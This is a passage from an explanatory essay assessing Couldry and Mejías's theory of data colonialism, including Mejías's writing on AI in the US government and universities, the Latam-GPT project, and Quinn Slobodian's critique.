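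Mejías and Couldry's answer to this objection is that the core of colonialism is a way of thinking. In 2021 they described it as the conviction that a few people are entitled to the world's resources, and Couldry told Cristaldi that this emphasis separates their work from some versions of digital colonialism. They have also argued that the West should stop claiming to own rationality, though no one should give up rationality itself. But in both books, their one-sentence definition of data colonialism is based on extraction. The objection therefore describes their theory fairly, though a theory can be useful without being decolonial in every respect.

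Historians are more likely to worry about the breadth of the comparison. In *Uneven development* (2026), Orit Halpern accepts that colonial history continues to shape data systems, but warns against drawing broad analogies between past empires and present platforms. She wants scholars to study particular colonial formations and their archives, and to trace how colonial patterns persist, change or break off. She was commenting on an article by Azadeh Akbari, not on Couldry and Mejías, but they are open to the same criticism. In the opening pages of *Data Grab*, they move from the Ndebele of southern Africa to the Bororo of Brazil, Dutch coffee in the East Indies and British cloth in India, and find the same four steps in each case.

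Mejías and Couldry say that comparing two things does not equate them, and that they cannot offer a table matching the Dutch East India Company to Google. Mejías adds that colonialism in Mexico looked very different from colonialism in India. These cautions are sensible but do not answer Halpern, who asks how a colonial practice reached a present-day company. Their closest example is the plantation, where owners' methods of accounting and controlling labour fed into modern management. The Requerimiento bears a memorable resemblance to a software licence but has no such link to one.

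The last complaint is that the theory lacks case studies. Mejías replies that he and Couldry left those to researchers in the places concerned. He calls their framework a "meta-theory" and admits that many scholars now distrust meta-theories. He and Couldry also defend only the claim that companies everywhere are trying to datafy life, not the claim that datafication turns out the same everywhere.

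A testable framework has to allow for a negative result. *Data Grab* implies one, since it objects to data that companies use purely for profit, "without social validation and public control". A researcher could compare a commercial health app with a public disease registry in the same city to see whether the harms differ as the theory predicts. Segura and Waisbord suggested another test when they argued that Latin America's weaker digital infrastructure would keep datafication from spreading there as it had in Europe and North America. Couldry and Mejías answered that China had managed it in less than half a century and that American companies were already building the connections. They added that research on similar Chinese efforts in Africa had yet to be done.

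## What does he say about AI, and how strong is his case?

Mejías published four opinion articles in 2025 on how governments, companies and universities use data and AI, all of which SUNY Oswego (2025) listed in its staff news. He wrote three alone: one on AI in the US government, one on generative AI in universities, and "Big Tech is powering Trump's immigration crackdown", which Al Jazeera ran in February. He and Couldry wrote the fourth, on data colonialism in the United States.

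### AI in the US government

In February 2025, Couldry and Mejías responded in Tech Policy Press to Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was taking over the data systems of federal agencies. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet, quoted the article in *Data Colonialism Comes Home To The US* (2025). In the quoted passages, Couldry and Mejías wrote that Musk's alliance with Donald Trump's government might seem shocking to people used to recent liberal capitalism, but that it "makes absolute sense within colonial history". They also said "surveillance capitalism" could no longer explain events, because the point was no longer just to make money from tracking users.

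In one way, DOGE fits the theory better than a phone app does, because people must file tax returns but can decline to install an app. Couldry and Mejías had told D'Alton that data colonialism is being built on "force, rather than choice", which is an exaggeration for apps. But DOGE also shows that their definition of data is hard to apply to governments, since agencies collected most of these records to run public programmes.

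Mejías returned to the subject alone in a 2025 Truthout article, *AI Isn't Going to Cut Government Bureaucracy*. He coined the term "artificial bureaucratic intelligence" for AI that replaces dismissed officials and applies procedure to the public. His main example is "catch and revoke", a State Department programme to cancel the visas of foreign students who took part in pro-Palestinian activism. Older systems, such as those for screening insurance claims, followed written criteria, so an investigator could at least examine their logic. Now, he says, an official can type "identify pro-Hamas students" and ask for deportation cases.

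Suppose the system flags a student who shared a news photograph of a protest. If it used written criteria, her lawyer could ask which one she had met and whether the system had applied it correctly. But a system that works from a prompt can flag her without anyone having decided whether sharing a photograph counts. Mejías adds that errors are useful to a government that wants to frighten people, because even those who have done nothing wrong cannot feel safe.

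He also explains why such a system needs both companies and the state. The law limits what the government may collect, but the government can buy health, financial and employment data from brokers. Companies normally see sensitive government records only under contract and with safeguards, and DOGE offered a way around those restrictions. He expects companies and the state to build a social credit system like the one Western commentators once criticised China for.

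His point about missing criteria is his strongest, because it would hold even if the AI were highly accurate. His forecast is weaker. He cites the group TechTonic Justice, which found that algorithms or AI already have some control over the lives of all 92 million low-income people in the United States. This shows that automated decisions are common, but the figure includes older systems with fixed criteria, so it doesn't show that prompts are replacing rules.

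### Generative AI in universities

Generative AI systems are trained on large collections of text, images or sound and produce new material of the same kinds. Mejías expanded his 2025 article on generative AI for the blog FutureU into *Artificial Intelligence as a Threat to Academic Labor* (2026), written for the American Association of University Professors. He argues that companies introduce AI mainly to raise profits by replacing or supplementing human labour, whatever they say about its social benefits. He fears that universities will demand more work from their staff, that research will become less reliable, and that teachers and students will stop trusting each other.

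The last of these had already happened to him. A year earlier he had been fairly confident that he could spot an assignment written by AI, but he no longer was, even with detection software. He could not assume that any student had written their own work, which he admits is probably unfair to most of them.

His harshest claim is that generative AI is a "plagiarism machine". He says it cannot reason or know anything and only recombines other people's work into the statistically best match for a request. He adds that it disguises where the material came from, which teachers punish students for doing. The claim about reasoning is out of date. AI systems now prove mathematical results that nobody had proved before, so they cannot be copying the proofs.

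The rest of the argument does not depend on that claim, because Mejías defines plagiarism as a social relationship in which someone passes off another person's content as their own. A student who asks a chatbot about the origins of writing may get three fluent paragraphs with no sign of whose ideas they contain, so she cannot credit the scholars behind them or check whether they were right. He argues persuasively that this damages learning, though a chatbot that links to its sources does less damage.

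He is less careful when he brings in the law. AI companies argue in court that training is "fair use", an exception to copyright, and he replies that they are plagiarising anyway. But plagiarism is separate from copyright infringement. A student can plagiarise a book that is out of copyright, for example. US courts have not settled whether training is fair use. Two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' training was, but in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* a court rejected the same defence from the maker of a legal search tool, which was not generative AI.

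### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America, is a good test of whether a public project can avoid what Mejías objects to. Chile's science ministry and its National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) lead the project, which they announced at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, according to InfoQ's *Latin America Launches Latam-GPT to Improve AI Cultural Relevance* (2025).

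Alexandra García, a project specialist at CENIA, gave an everyday reason for it in The World's *An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America* (2025). She had asked a chatbot how Chileans eat sopaipillas, fried discs of pumpkin dough usually served with mustard, chilli sauce or syrup, and it gave her a recipe for fried bread with honey. Her team wanted a model whose data people could trace, and did not aim to compete with the big commercial models. She said the universities, libraries, newsrooms and Indigenous communities that supplied the data had all given explicit permission.

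Mejías (2025) posted in April that such projects "don't do enough to challenge the extractivist and capitalist premises of GenAI". Extractivism is an economic pattern in which outsiders take something of value and give little back to those it came from. He told The World that local data would not change the result if the economic and political structures stayed the same. He also warned that a regional model could erase communities that rarely appear in the media or in academic work, even if nobody intended it.

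His other worry was the environment. The World illustrated this with an estimate that training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, used more than 700,000 litres of water. That is less than a third of an Olympic swimming pool, so it is a weak argument against training one model for a whole region. The location was a better reason for concern, because CENIA planned to eventually move Latam-GPT to a solar-powered data centre in the Atacama Desert, one of the driest places on Earth, where lithium mining has already caused disputes with Indigenous communities over water.

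Latam-GPT's launch slipped from June 2025 to late 2025 and then to 10 February 2026, when Chile and 15 other countries presented the model in Santiago in front of President Gabriel Boric (Latin America Reports, *Latam GPT*, 2026). CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, said in IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) that the model let Latin America join the AI revolution "as an active participant". But Alejandro Barros, an engineering professor at the University of Chile, thought it had "no chance" against the major models because of its tiny budget, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). An early customer, the Chilean company Digevo, planned to use the model's grasp of local slang in customer service for airlines and shops, according to the same report.

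The finished model depends on American companies more than the talk of sovereignty suggests. A copy of CENIA's model card, its technical description of the model, shows that the team built LatamGPT 1.0 on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They continued training it on Latin American data, then trained it to follow instructions better. García's assurance about permission can therefore cover only the data her team added, which was more than 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, of Spanish and Portuguese. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Meta's licence also still governs what people may do with LatamGPT, although Linna (2026) calls the model open source in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*.

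It also runs on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In October 2026 Microsoft and CENIA signed a two-year memorandum that begins with $250,000 in Azure credits, valid until February 2027. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) notes that the memorandum does not specify the terms on which others may modify or reuse the model.

Mejías was therefore right that local data would not free the project from the companies that dominate AI, but the result need not be the same. A public body leads Latam-GPT and asked for the data it added, whereas most commercial developers did not ask for theirs. His objections also conflict, because training a model from scratch would have reduced the dependence on Meta but used far more electricity and water. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) notes that Switzerland has built its own model, but Latam-GPT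 could hardly have afforded to do the same, given that $250,000 of computing was significant enough to announce.

In The World, Sebastián Lehuedé, a Chilean researcher at King's College London, asked the more useful question of whether such tools would help Latin America deal with inequality, human rights, climate change and democratic decline. Customer service for airlines is not a promising start, but the case studies that CENIA and Microsoft plan in education, health and public services are closer to what he had in mind.

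### Within, against and beyond the system

Mejías favours the approach in *Data Grab*, which is to work within, against and beyond the system. He told Prithwi that protest achieves little if people ignore mainstream politics, and that politics is not enough unless people also imagine alternatives.

Mejías and others at SUNY Oswego, his campus, worked within the system by starting a petition to demand that the university and its suppliers get explicit consent before using anyone's data for generative AI. They argue that people who let the university use their data for teaching and administration never agreed to this new purpose. In the AAUP article, he invites other campuses to copy the petition's text. He calls a complete ban on AI unrealistic and suggests that universities match every dollar they spend on adopting it with a dollar for critical questions about it. He would also let students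 look for "AI-free" courses, in which the lecturer does not use AI to plan lessons, produce material or grade work.

The grassroots resistance to DOGE that he and Couldry called for is an example of working against the system. He also includes cultural resistance, for people who would be in danger if they protested openly. Working beyond the system means building technology on different terms. The World reports, for example, that Mexican feminist collectives run their own servers to host websites and keep activists' data away from the big platforms. His own contribution is Tierra Común, the network he co-founded.

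The petition also helps explain why he insists he is not "anti-data", since it would let Oswego keep using digital records to teach and run the college. He also thinks AI can be a great tutor in subjects such as mathematics if it supplements human teachers. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the core of generative AI is incompatible with academic integrity, because the same training produces both the maths tutor and the essay writer.

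Neither the Truthout nor the AAUP article discusses AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Mejías comes closest when he calls artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can) "a fantasy peddled by the right-wing tech oligarchy", but he doesn't say what would follow if someone built it. Unlike the many alignment researchers who fear an AI that stops obeying people, he fears an AI bureaucrat that follows every instruction "no matter how disastrous the results".

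In one article he blames both US parties for decades of deregulation, and in the other he asks universities to include a right to opt out in their privacy policies, with some way of checking that they respect it. He does not back a particular AI law in either article.

### Slobodian's "Digital Bandung"

Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, challenged the colonial comparison itself in *Digital Bandung* (The Ideas Letter, 2026). He discusses several recent books that describe technology companies as empires, and gives Couldry and Mejías particular attention. He welcomes the interest in power, land and energy, and accepts that the word "empire" can stir people to act, but he thinks it adds little to an analysis of capitalism.

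Couldry and Mejías replied on 1 December 2026. *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (Couldry and Mejías, 2026) begins with Pope Leo XIV, who used the term "colonialism" for the power of the AI industry in an encyclical that May. His choice of word is striking because the Requerimiento had rested on a pope's grant of land, but it shows only that the word appeals to people outside universities. Couldry and Mejías argue that colonialism comes down to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of an elite, and a mindset that justifies the seizure. They find both in AI companies, which treat almost everything that writers, artists, musicians and film-makers have produced as free training material, and whose infrastructure uses a lot of land and natural resources.

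This example helps them answer one of Slobodian's objections. He argues that people under direct colonial rule almost inevitably noticed it, whereas most people do not see companies harvesting their data and often need someone else to point it out. But an illustrator who finds that a model can imitate her style knows what has happened. She never clicked "accept", and although she still has her drawings, she may lose commissions to the model. That is closer to dispossession than anything a running app does. Slobodian's objection still applies to the people who use the app.

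Couldry and Mejías are closer to Slobodian on capitalism than they sound. They agree with him that it remains the "world-ordering mode of production", and say they are tracing the colonial history that led to its present stage. This is consistent with the preface to *The Costs of Connection*, where they had already written that capitalism drives the new colonialism. But they still have to show what the concept of colonialism adds to that of capitalism. Mejías's AAUP article is awkward for them because it explains the whole problem through capitalism, and the word "colonialism" appears only in the title of his book.

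Latam-GPT is a better case for the word "colonialism". Lehuedé observes that Latin America supplies minerals, energy and low-paid labour to the AI industry, and the region gets back models built by companies elsewhere. Colonial history explains a good deal about why the region is so often in this position, which capitalism alone does not explain.

But the same project supports another of Slobodian's criticisms. He says empires rarely ruled by force alone and depended on a "comprador" class of local middlemen who found goods for the colonisers or governed for them. Slobodian thinks Couldry and Mejías treat these go-betweens as a passing feature of conquest. CENIA adapts an American model, runs it on an American cloud and brings in the region's institutions. "Comprador" is a harsh word for people who are trying to reduce their dependence, but a theory that has only colonisers and colonised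 has no place for them. Couldry and Mejías could adopt the idea without changing much of their argument. Slobodian draws his corrections from the history of empires, which makes it harder for him to maintain that the comparison adds little.

He also says that users get real pleasure from their phones, and that skipping a trip to a distant shop gives them time for better things. Couldry and Mejías write of a "myth of convenience", and he replies that the pleasures are "not only myths". Neither of their two principles addresses this objection. They could fairly say that people can enjoy a service and still have no say over its terms, but then "force, rather than choice" is the wrong description.

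Slobodian's point about money is more limited. More than half of Americans own technology shares, directly or through pensions and other funds, so he suggests they are "digital creoles" who both gain from the system and lose to it. This counts against Couldry and Mejías's claim that data colonialism happens everywhere, including in rich countries. But it has little bearing on a driver in Lusaka with no pension fund. Owning a few hundred dollars of an index fund also doesn't give anyone a say in what Meta does.

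The two sides come closest to agreeing on what to do. Slobodian complains that critics of digital empires rarely call for digital nationalism, and suggests a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement", but Mejías had already proposed a non-aligned movement for technology in 2020. They differ over who should lead it. Slobodian looks to governments, as Latin American countries did in the 1970s and 1980s when they demanded a fairer international order for information. He also cites Brazil's legal fight with Musk's platform X. Mejías distrusts the idea of national sovereignty and wants public governance that does not depend on it. He has not yet explained who would pay for the computers.
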